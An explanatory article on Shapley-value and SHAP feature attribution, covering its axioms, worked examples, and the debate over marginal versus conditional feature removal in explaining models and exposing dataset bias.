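# Shapley values and feature-importance methods: explaining black-box models and finding hidden dataset bias

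## What does it mean to explain a prediction by scoring its inputs?

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a score for how much it raised or lowered the output. An input might be a word, a patch of an image or a column in a table. The best-known methods are based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. People use the scores to check whether a model makes its predictions for sensible reasons and to find faults it has learned from its training data.

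A standard example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a bad photo classifier that called a husky a wolf because there was snow in the picture. Such a classifier would look accurate on more photographs of wolves in snow and huskies elsewhere. Scoring each region of the image might reveal the fault, because the snow would score higher than the animal.

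### Models, data and scores

A model here is a program whose settings come from examples instead of a programmer's rules. Each example pairs inputs with a label, the answer the model should give. A feature is any input that gets its own score, such as a column in a table of loan applicants or, usually, a word in a text. The features people see can differ from the ones the model computes with. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues score patches of similar neighbouring pixels, although the network works with three colour values for every pixel.

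Developers usually split their examples at random into training data, which they use to adjust the model's settings, and test data, which they keep out of training. The model's accuracy on the test data, the share of its predictions that are correct, measures how well it handles new examples. But both sets come from the same source, so a coincidental pattern in the training data also appears in the test data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned their locations. A rule based on shape, or on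 the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), would have done equally well on the original test, so more test data of the same kind could not have shown which of the three rules the network had learned.

The same thing happens with real data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to sort newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94.0% of the test posts correctly, but only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would get about 50%. The attributions highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. After the researchers removed many such words by hand and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the test posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing by test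 accuracy would have picked the version that did worse on the web pages.

People can understand some models by reading them directly. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give the example of a decision tree, where a reader can follow the branches from the root to the answer. A deep neural network, by contrast, is a black-box model, which means that anyone can observe its outputs but nobody can find the reasons for them by inspecting its inner workings. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, add that opacity depends on who is looking, so a model may be clear to its developers but opaque to a doctor who has to act on its predictions.

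An attribution is the full set of scores for one prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko introduce the idea with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. Passengers had a 32% chance of survival on average, and a simple model put this passenger's chance at 67%. The scores account for the difference. Being female raised her chance a good deal, travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly. The same model would give another passenger different scores. Global importance is a score for how much a feature matters to the model over a whole dataset, and it can differ from the feature's score for a single case. A rare symptom may hardly ever affect a hospital model's predictions, yet one patient's prediction may depend on it entirely.

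Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from other kinds of explanation, such as giving similar examples or describing what would have led to another answer. They argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions. Someone has to decide what to compare the prediction with (the 32% in the Titanic case) and what it means for a feature to be absent, and different decisions give different scores. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the features in the same order.

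Afroogh and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that if an explanation matched a black-box model in every respect, the model would no longer be a black box and nobody would need the explanation, so any explanation people do offer is either unfaithful to the model or faithful to an unknown degree. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from much the same premise but draw the milder conclusion that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler model to approximate it. How much the objection matters seems to depend on the use. Afroogh and colleagues focus on explanations meant to win end users' trust, and they set debugging aside as a secondary benefit. If a developer suspects a problem like the snow, an imperfect score can still help them decide what to test next.

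### Three kinds of dataset bias

Snow in the wolf pictures is a spurious cue, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection to what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature more strictly, as one that carries information about the answer that the genuine features lack during training, but carries none once the model is in use. Models readily pick up such cues because training rewards good performance on the training data, and ignoring the cue would make that performance worse.

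Spurious cues are one form of dataset bias, a systematic difference between a dataset and the conditions where people will use the model. The difference can be in the inputs, the groups the data cover, or the labels.

The usual example of a misleading input is the grass in photographs of cows. Most of these photographs show cows on grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass, but Geirhos and colleagues describe how such networks fail on a cow on a beach. The pattern reflects where cows stand rather than a mistake in collecting the pictures, so a bigger collection does not necessarily help. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets usually contain many patterns that a network can exploit in this way.

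Under-representation is a different fault, in which a dataset has too few examples of some group, though no single picture in it need be misleading. Geirhos and colleagues mention networks that recognise faces accurately in general but make many errors on faces from minority groups. They do not discuss the cause, but a training set with few such faces would produce that pattern.

Labels can also measure the wrong thing. Geirhos and colleagues mention a model that predicted hiring decisions from résumés and favoured men. One plausible reading is that the label recorded whom an employer had hired, when the employer presumably wanted to know who would do the job well. A model that predicts past hiring decisions perfectly will also reproduce any prejudice in them.

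Attribution is much better at revealing the first of these faults than the other two. If a classifier relies on grass, the grass in the picture can receive a high score. If a group is missing from the data, the input contains nothing to highlight, and the scores themselves may be worse for that group's members. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that explanations approximating the model around a single case become less stable where a minority group has few training examples. If the label is wrong, the scores may even look reassuring, because they might fall on education and experience, as a recruiter would want, while the model predicts the wrong outcome. The test data would not reveal the error either, because they carry the same label.

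### Four questions about one score

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the applicant's postcode has the largest score against it. People may want to learn quite different things from that number:

- Did this model use the postcode?
- Would a different postcode have changed the decision?
- Does living at that postcode make people default on their loans?
- Does the model treat ethnic groups unequally, with the postcode standing in for ethnicity?

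Attribution methods come closest to answering the question about use, but it is still easy to confuse a spurious cue in the data with one the model uses. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied a large collection of sentence pairs labelled for relations such as contradiction. When the word "never" appears, the odds of the label "contradiction" are almost three times as high. That alone does not show that any model relies on the word. The paper therefore tested ten such cues by having a language model rewrite sentences to remove each cue while keeping the meaning, then checking whether the predicted probability of the associated label fell. The results differed between BERT and RoBERTa, two related text models trained on the same data. The probability fell for nine of the ten cues in BERT and for six in RoBERTa, which did not rely on the contradiction cues that BERT used.

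The applicant probably cares more about what would change the output. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) distinguishes explanations that only identify the attributes behind a decision from those that also cover the decision boundary, the line at which the output flips. Knowing which attributes the model used does not tell a user how far one of them would have to move before the decision changed. For example, a model might refuse anyone who has either a missed payment or a past bankruptcy. If an applicant has both, a fair division of the blame would give each a share, but clearing up only one would not change the decision.

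Explanation in this field generally means understanding how a model works, "not how the world works", as Afroogh and colleagues put it. A bank that wants fewer defaults needs to know what causes them, and a feature can predict an outcome without causing it. A debt collector's letter is an excellent sign of default, but stopping the letters would not prevent defaults. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) built small simulated datasets in which they knew every cause, trained a predictor on them and computed SHAP scores for its features. A feature that was a result of the outcome got a high score, though changing it would not have changed the outcome. A real cause got a low score when its whole effect ran through another feature that was also an input to the predictor. Neither result is an error in SHAP, which describes what helps the predictor, but it would be a mistake to read the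 ranking as a list of things to change.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. A proxy is another feature that carries information about it, as a postcode may do where ethnic groups live in different districts. If the bank leaves ethnicity out of its data, ethnicity cannot receive a score, and the postcode may take over its role. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* calls this "correlation laundering", in which the proxy receives the credit and neutral-looking scores hide discrimination. An attribution also describes only one decision about one person, while detecting unequal treatment of groups requires comparing many decisions.

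### From Shapley to SHAP

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in a 1953 paper on games in which players cooperate. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", or roughly how much a player adds on average by joining a randomly formed group. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it a central concept of cooperative game theory and notes its use in economic and political models.

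More than half a century passed before the Shapley value became a general way to explain classifiers. Around 2008, two research groups had methods that could explain any classifier's prediction by hiding one feature at a time and observing how the prediction changed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko saw that this fails in cases like the missed payment and the bankruptcy. Hiding either fact alone doesn't change the prediction, so the method scores both as unimportant. They instead treated the features as players and the prediction as the payout, and considered every combination of features. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so in 2010 they also showed how to estimate the scores from a random sample.

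The idea spread slowly. Molnar (2023), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, suggests some reasons: few people were interested in explaining models at the time, the papers came without code, and the estimates took too long to compute for images or text.

Interest grew in 2016 with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues presented alongside the husky example. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, with some words or image patches missing, and records the black-box model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in the sum are the scores. LIME does not use the Shapley value, but it also produces one number per feature for one prediction.

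In 2017, Lundberg and Lee connected Shapley values to other feature-scoring methods with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They pointed out that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores. They then proved that, once you choose how to represent missing features, Shapley values are the only scores of this form that meet three conditions they considered desirable. Molnar credits SHAP's success partly to good timing and a prominent conference, and partly to a free software package that let people add the scores to their own projects. The package no longer uses the 2017 paper's estimation procedure by default, but it kept the name, and people now use "SHAP values" and "Shapley values" almost interchangeably for the resulting scores.

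## How does the Shapley value divide a prediction among features?

Shapley designed his value for cooperative games. A cooperative game has a set of players and a value function, usually written v, which gives the payout that each group of players could earn by working together. Game theorists call any such group a coalition, including the empty group and the group of all players. The value function gives only group totals, and the Shapley value turns these into a share for each player.

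The features are the players, and the model's output is the payout. The value of a coalition of features is the model's output when it has only those features. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so we assume for now that someone has already chosen what replaces them.

### A photo with three parts

Take a photo with an animal (A), snow (S) and a caption (C). A classifier gives it these "wolf" scores when only some of the parts are visible:

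| Visible parts | "Wolf" score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A | 0.30 |
| S | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 |
| A and S | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.40 |
| S and C | 0.50 |
| A, S and C | 0.90 |

The whole photo scores 0.80 more than a blank one, and the task is to divide that 0.80 among the animal, the snow and the caption. This is difficult because how much a part adds depends on what is already visible. The animal adds 0.20 to a blank picture but 0.40 once the snow and the caption are there. Hiding only the animal lowers the full photo's score by 0.40, hiding only the snow lowers it by 0.50, and hiding only the caption lowers it by 0.10. These drops add up to 1.00, which is more than 0.80. Revealing each part on its own gives gains of 0.20, 0.40 and 0, which add up to only 0.60.

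The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over every order in which the parts could appear. Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* compares the features to people entering a room one at a time in random order, where each gets credit for the change in the prediction on arrival. Three parts can arrive in six orders:

| Order | Animal adds | Snow adds | Caption adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, S, C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
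| A, C, S | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| S, A, C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| S, C, A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| C, A, S | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| C, S, A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

In the first row, for example, adding the animal raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, adding the snow raises it to 0.80, and adding the caption raises it to 0.90. The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. The snow has the largest, which warns a developer that this prediction depends more on the snow than on the animal.

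### The formula and its weights

The usual formula gives the same averages without listing the orders. For feature i out of n features, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all features, T is any coalition that leaves out i, and |T| is the number of features in T. The term in square brackets is i's marginal contribution, the amount i adds when it joins T. The fraction is the share of feature orders in which exactly the members of T come before i. The members of T can be ordered in |T|! ways (3! means 3 × 2 × 1), the features after i in (n − |T| − 1)! ways, and all n features in n! ways.

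The animal comes first in two of the six orders, second after the snow in one, second after the caption in one, and last in two. Its score is therefore (2 × 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 2 × 0.40) / 6 = 0.30.

These weights give every coalition size the same total influence, so a single very small or very large coalition can have a large weight. With 20 features, the empty coalition has as much weight in a feature's score as all 92,378 coalitions of nine other features combined. Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative, the Banzhaf value, which weights every coalition equally. It gives the same three scores for this photo, but its scores do not always add up to the total. If a model's output rose from 0 to 1 only when all three parts were visible, each part's Banzhaf value would be 1/4, leaving a quarter of the output unassigned.

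### Four axioms

Averaging over orders is only one of many ways to divide the 0.80. The standard argument for the Shapley value is that it alone satisfies four conditions, or axioms.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the full output and the empty one. Here, 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.80. Shapley values always meet this requirement because every order starts with the blank picture and ends with the full one, so each row of the table also adds up to 0.80.

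Symmetry requires that two features get equal Shapley values if they add the same amount as each other to every coalition. The animal and the snow don't meet this condition because the snow adds more to a blank picture. If the snow scored only 0.30 alone and 0.40 with the caption, as the animal does, both would get Shapley values of about 0.37.

The null player axiom gives a score of zero to any feature that never changes the output. The caption adds nothing to a blank picture or to the snow alone, but it adds 0.10 whenever the animal is visible, so it is not a null player and its score is 0.05.

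Additivity requires that when the payouts of two games with the same players are added, coalition by coalition, each player's score in the combined game is the sum of that player's scores in the separate games. Suppose the classifier adds the outputs of two programs. The first ignores the caption, and its Shapley values are 0.25 for the animal and 0.45 for the snow. The second outputs 0.10 when the animal and the caption are both visible and 0 otherwise, so each of them gets 0.05. The sums are 0.30 for the animal, 0.45 for the snow and 0.05 for the caption, as before.

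### Why no other rule satisfies all four

The proof breaks a game into simple pieces. Each piece is a bonus that appears only when every member of some coalition is visible. The photo needs four of them:

- 0.20 for the animal
- 0.40 for the snow
- 0.10 for the animal and the snow together
- 0.10 for the animal and the caption together

Every number in the first table equals the starting score of 0.10 plus the bonuses that apply. For example, the score for the animal and the caption together is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.40.

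The axioms determine each feature's share of a single piece. In the animal-and-snow bonus, the caption is a null player and gets nothing. The animal and the snow are interchangeable, so symmetry makes their shares equal, and completeness makes each share 0.05. By additivity, each feature's final score is the sum of its shares across the pieces. The animal gets 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.30, the snow gets 0.45 and the caption gets 0.05.

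Every game has exactly one such breakdown. Each feature's bonus is what it gains alone, each pair's bonus is whatever the solo gains leave unexplained, and so on for larger groups. Some bonuses may be negative. In the earlier example of a bank that refuses anyone with a missed payment or a past bankruptcy, each fact alone is enough for a refusal, so the pair gets a bonus of −1 to avoid counting the refusal twice. Splitting that bonus equally leaves each fact with 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

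The argument needs symmetry. A rule that always used the order animal, snow, caption would give 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10 and satisfy the other three axioms. Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry followed from the three conditions in their 2017 proof. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, correct this by showing that a fixed order like the one above meets those three conditions without producing Shapley values.

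### What uniqueness leaves open

The theorem applies once someone has chosen a value function. Different ways of filling in hidden features produce different games, each with its own Shapley values. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one game over another, but it still rules out other divisions once the game is fixed. So it seems too strong to conclude, as Sundararajan and Najmi do, that having many possible games makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" for explaining models.

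The scores also depend on which features are chosen as players. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that counting an exact copy of a feature as an extra player can change all the scores, even though the predictions stay the same. If the snow in the photo is split into two halves, and either half gives the classifier everything it gets from the snow, each half scores about 0.22 and the animal about 0.32. The animal now ranks first, so a developer who looked only at the highest score would miss the snow.

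Rules for dividing money may also be unsuitable for explanations. Partners who split a profit have to hand out all of it, but an explanation doesn't have to divide up the whole prediction. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, question why importance should add up when features interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a score ten times as large makes a feature ten times as important. They are writing about importance across a whole population, but the problem arises for single predictions too. For example, the caption's score is 0.05, but revealing the caption always changes the output by either 0 or 0.10.

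Sundararajan and Najmi treat completeness as part of the problem, since the aim is to divide the whole difference in output among the features. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know where the 0.80 came from, but completeness isn't necessary for someone who only wants to rank the features.

### Does additivity mean anything for an explanation?

Kumar and colleagues argue that additivity is the weak point because adding two games has no obvious meaning here. They quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without additivity, other rules are possible. One of their examples gives null players nothing and splits the total equally among the remaining features, so the animal, the snow and the caption would each get about 0.27. That would be a poor explanation, and Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity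 seems necessary to get meaningful scores for a model that is a simple sum.

The additivity axiom does have a natural meaning for some models. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so a user can explain each tree separately and average the scores. *Asymmetric Shapley Values* (2019) extends this to any weighted sum of models. This approach works only on the scale where the outputs add up. If a classifier sums its trees' outputs and then converts the total into a probability, the scores for that probability are generally not the sum of the trees' scores. In *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), adding games means pooling datasets, but the payout is how well a model fits the data, not a single prediction.

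Sundararajan and Najmi offer a more general defence. An attribution describes any model as if it were a sum of separate effects, so the scores should preserve that structure when a model has it. This argument is persuasive for forests and weighted sums, but less so for a single neural network that does not divide into meaningful parts.

A better reply may be that the Shapley value can be derived without assuming additivity. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) applies an alternative set of axioms from the economist Peyton Young to classifiers. Young kept completeness and symmetry but replaced the other two axioms with marginality, which requires a feature's score to depend only on what it adds to each coalition. If the caption adds the same amount to each coalition in two models, it must get the same score in both. This requirement is easier to relate to an explanation than the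 addition of games, and it rules out the equal split, where the caption's score would rise if the snow became more influential. This argument will not convince anyone who doubts that marginal contributions are the right starting point.

In *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, Neyman (1989) narrowed the requirement differently, by proving that the axioms single out the Shapley value even when they apply only to one game, its restrictions to smaller sets of players, and sums and differences of these. For the photo, we would only have to consider combining versions of the same game in which some parts stay hidden, rather than unrelated models.

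A more recent objection is that Shapley values can produce poor rankings. In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge a ranking by revealing the players from first to last and adding up the payouts along the way. In the photo, the Shapley ranking of snow, animal, caption gives 0.50 + 0.80 + 0.90 = 2.20, the best possible total. Li and colleagues present two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking is also the best possible, but when the games are added together, the Shapley ranking of the combined game is the worst possible. A random search found this example instantly, and they say many more exist. But its payouts jump erratically between −10 and 9, so it does not show how often trained models behave this way.

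### Where interactions go

A Shapley value combines a feature's effect on its own and its share of joint effects with other features into one number. A model without interactions that always added 0.30 for the animal, 0.45 for the snow and 0.05 for the caption would get the same Shapley values as the classifier in the example. The scores therefore cannot show that the caption matters only when the animal is visible. A developer who tested the caption on pictures of empty snow would find no effect, despite its score of 0.05.

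Kumar and colleagues give the more extreme case of a model that multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and average zero, hiding any one of them makes the expected output zero. The whole output therefore depends on having all the features together, and the Shapley value splits it equally among them. With inputs of 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/3. Whether this equal split is misleading depends on what the user wants to know. Raising any one input by 10% raises the output by 10%, so in that sense the features matter equally. But adding 0.1 to the smallest input doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the largest raises it by only 1%.

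*Beyond Additivity* (Jialai She, 2025) considers winner-takes-all payouts, where a coalition earns only what its strongest member would earn alone. For players with strengths 1, 2 and 3, the Shapley values are about 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83. The paper treats such results as distortions and proposes learning a rescaling of the payouts under which individual contributions add up. However, the Shapley values divide the 3 that the group earns, while the strengths add up to 6, so the values are a sensible way to share the payout but a poor estimate of each player's strength.

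Interaction indices report the joint effects of features separately from their individual effects. Sarpong and Commey describe one, the Shapley–Taylor index, which scores groups of features up to a chosen size. With a limit of two, it gives the animal 0.20, the snow 0.40 and the caption 0, plus 0.10 each for the animal–snow and animal–caption pairs. The caption therefore affects the prediction only in combination with the animal.

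There is more than one such index, and the choice of axioms again determines which one results. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) proves that an index based on the Banzhaf value is the only one to satisfy a different set of four axioms. For a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 only when all three parts are visible, that index gives each pair 1/2, while the Shapley–Taylor index with a limit of two gives each pair 1/3. The explanations also get longer quickly, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs.

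## What does it mean to remove a feature from a model?

The photo example left open what replaces a hidden feature. A bank's model that expects an income, an age and a postcode can't make a prediction from the income alone, so someone has to decide what to use in place of the age and postcode. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) finds 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and describes each by how it removes features, which output it tracks and how it summarises the changes. Choosing the Shapley value settles only how to summarise the changes.

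### Four ways to fill the gap

Let $x$ be the input to explain, $f$ the model and $T$ the coalition of features that stay. We write $x_T$ for the values of those features and $\bar T$ for the removed features.

The simplest option is a single reference input r, such as an all-black image or an average loan applicant. Each removed feature takes its value from r:

$$v(T) = f(x_T, r_{\bar T})$$

The scores then account for the difference between this input and that reference. Sundararajan and Najmi see the choice of reference as a useful control. For example, a refused applicant cannot become younger, so the bank could pick a reference applicant of the same age. Age then scores zero, and the other features account for the whole difference.

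Marginal removal uses many references and averages the results:

$$v(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})\bigr]$$

Here X is a random example from the reference data. In practice, the software takes rows from that data, replaces part of each row with the applicant's kept values, runs the model on the results and averages the outputs. The values for the removed features all come from the same row, so they fit each other, but they may not fit the applicant's values.

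Conditional removal averages only over cases that match the kept values:

$$v(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T\bigr]$$

If we remove a person's body weight and keep their height of two metres, marginal removal fills in weights from the whole population, while conditional removal fills in weights from very tall people. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules agree when the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

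The last option is to train a separate model, $f_T$, for each coalition, using only the features in it:

$$v(T) = f_T(x_T)$$

Training a separate model on each subset of features avoids having to fill in values for the removed ones, but ten features already require 1,024 models. The result also doesn't explain the original model alone, because most of the outputs come from models other than the one that made the prediction.

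### Two features that are always equal

A small example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how much the choice matters. Two features, x1 and x2, are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The model is f = x1, so it ignores x2 completely. For the input (1, 1), the coalitions have these values:

| Features kept | Single reference (0, 0) | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
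|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of x1** | **1** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Score of x2** | **0** | **0** | **0.25** |

The rules differ most when only x2 remains. Marginal removal draws x1 from the whole dataset, so the average output is 0.5. Under conditional removal, x1 must be 1 because x2 is 1, so the output is 1. Conditional removal therefore gives x2 a score of 0.25, the average of the 0.5 it adds when it comes first and the 0 it adds when it comes second.

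The unused feature x2 receives half the credit without violating the null player axiom, which gives zero credit to a player that never changes the payout. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the game, not the model. In the conditional game, x2 changes the payout because knowing x2 reveals x1.

Retraining gives the same 0.25 and 0.25 if the label always equals x1. A model trained on x2 alone would learn to use x2, so the scores could not show which of the two the original model relied on. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, found a similar match in real data when they predicted whether people had ever taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate random forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions, and the resulting scores, averaged over the dataset, agreed with those from conditional removal on a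 single forest. They also show that the two methods agree if the model predicts the true probabilities, because conditional removal then gives the best prediction available from the kept features, which is also what a well-trained smaller model would learn.

### The case for marginal removal

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal in 2017, but found it hard to compute. Their software approximated it with marginal removal, assuming that the features were independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal removal is the right definition, and that attempts to improve it by modelling the dependence between features make the scores worse.

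They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Changing a person's actual height would also change their weight, but anyone can change the model's height input without changing its weight input, and the output depends only on the inputs. To find out what an input does, we should therefore set it by hand and let the others vary as they usually do, as marginal removal does. This requires no knowledge of real-world causal relationships, though some later value functions try to include it.

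Sundararajan and Najmi also found non-zero scores for unused features in practice. They trained a linear model on ten features from the records of 442 diabetes patients, and the fitted model used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional removal gave non-zero scores to the other seven. If the model had been supposed to ignore one of those seven, an auditor could have wrongly concluded that the model used it.

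### The case for conditional removal

The main objection to marginal removal is that it runs the model on inputs that cannot occur. In the example with two equal features, it needs the model's output for (1, 0) and (0, 1). This did no harm with f = x1. The model f = 11·x1 − 10·x2 makes the same predictions as f = x1 whenever the features are equal, but marginal removal gives scores of 5.5 and −5 for a prediction only 0.5 above average. These scores describe the formula correctly, but they depend entirely on the model's outputs for impossible inputs. Conditional removal still gives each feature 0.25.

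Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's sex changed. The new network was as accurate as the old one and made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data, yet the score for sex fell to zero under marginal removal. The explanations of the two networks were much the same under conditional removal. The zero is a fair description of a network that hardly responds to the sex field, but it would be wrong to infer that the network now treats men and women more equally.

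Impossible inputs can also make an explanation wrong when nobody has tampered with the model. Frye and colleagues generated data in which 20 features were all noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five features showed the opposite value from the rest. A detector found every outlier, and a correct explanation would give the five highest scores to those five features. Marginal removal failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional removal made far fewer errors. Marginal removal fails because it pastes values from one example into another. This creates new mismatches, so the detector flags the pasted inputs.

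### Why experiments have not settled the dispute

Both sides have tested their methods on linear models, with opposite results. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) simulated three features and varied the correlation between them. Marginal removal did well when the correlation was zero, but every alternative they tried did better once the correlation passed 0.05. Janzing and colleagues trained linear models on smartphone sensor data and found that marginal removal was more accurate.

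The results conflict because the two groups compared the methods against different reference values. Aas and colleagues measured each method's distance from the exact conditional scores. Janzing and colleagues compared the scores with each feature's coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, which for a linear model is the marginal score. These experiments can show how well a method calculates a quantity, but not which quantity people should want.

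Another problem with conditional removal is that it has to be estimated from data. Suppose no other row shares any of an applicant's exact values. Keeping any one feature then leaves the applicant as the only match, so the output is already at its final value. The first feature in each order gets all the credit, and since each feature comes first equally often, all the scores are equal. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data gave all ten features identical scores. Counting nearby values as matches avoided this, but the scores then changed with the definition of "nearby".

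Aas and colleagues therefore estimate the missing values in other ways. One method assumes that the features follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, and another gives more weight to training rows that resemble the applicant. The weighting method worked well when at most about three features were kept. With more, close matches become rare, and it did worse than the bell-shaped model. Frye and colleagues instead train a second network to predict the first one's output from partly hidden inputs. On the drug data, its average squared error was 0.0441, compared with 0.0634 for marginal removal and a lowest possible error of 0.0436. They could calculate that minimum only because the data had ten yes-or-no features, and with more complicated data a user has no exact answer to check against.

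Researchers still have no agreed default for removing a feature. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent versions of TreeSHAP, the SHAP software for decision trees, use marginal removal by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which estimates conditional scores with large pretrained models for tables, calls the conditional version standard. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes newer value functions that handle dependent features differently from both. Sundararajan and Najmi had already listed many methods that were all called Shapley values. Only some retrained the model, and those that filled in values drew them from different distributions.

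Marginal removal seems the better choice for a developer who wants to know which inputs a model uses, as long as the features are not so closely related that most of the filled-in cases are absurd. Conditional removal is better for finding out which facts about a person the prediction reflects, whichever column carries them. It can give credit to a column that the model does not use, as it does with x2.

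### Filling in part of an image

Neighbouring parts of an image depend on each other so strongly that almost any simple fill looks unnatural. The fill can also determine whether an attribution reveals a misleading background. Suppose a classifier's "wolf" score is just the average brightness of the background, from 0 for black to 1 for white. In a photo of a husky, the snow has a brightness of 0.9, so the "wolf" score is 0.9. This is how far the score drops when different fills replace the snow:

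| What replaces the snow | Brightness of the fill | Drop in "wolf" score |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.9 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| White | 1 | −0.1 |
| Heavy blur of the same snow | 0.9 | 0 |
| Forest from another photo | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Newly generated snow | 0.9 | 0 |

The classifier depends entirely on the background in every row, but a developer who used blur would see no sign of it. To a developer who used white, the snow would seem to count slightly against "wolf".

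Black works well here because snow is bright. It would change little in a photo taken at night, and *Hide and Seek* (2026) includes a white fill for regions that are already close to black. The network can also react to a plain fill, even one that looks empty to a person. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave networks images containing only fill, and for most kinds of fill the networks still confidently predicted a class.

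Blurring removes fine detail but keeps most of a region's average colour, as *Hide and Seek* points out. It would therefore hide the texture of fur or leaves much better than a field of snow. *Explaining by Removing* adds that blurring fails to remove large objects such as mountains. Blurring doesn't count as removal under that paper's definition, because the output still depends on the pixels that are supposed to be missing.

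For images, marginal removal replaces pixels with pixels from other images, so the result depends on which images supply them. If half the reference photos had snow like the husky's and half had the forest, the average drop in the example would be 0.3 instead of 0.6. If every reference photo had snow, the drop would be close to zero, so a strongly biased dataset can hide its bias when it also serves as the reference data. The mixed images can also be unrealistic. Frye and colleagues show handwritten digits with some pixels replaced from other digits, and the results barely resemble numbers. Their network could make sensible predictions from such mixtures only when most of the original pixels remained. Conditional removal gave maps that followed the pen strokes more clearly, but a map that looks sensible to people doesn't necessarily describe the network more accurately.

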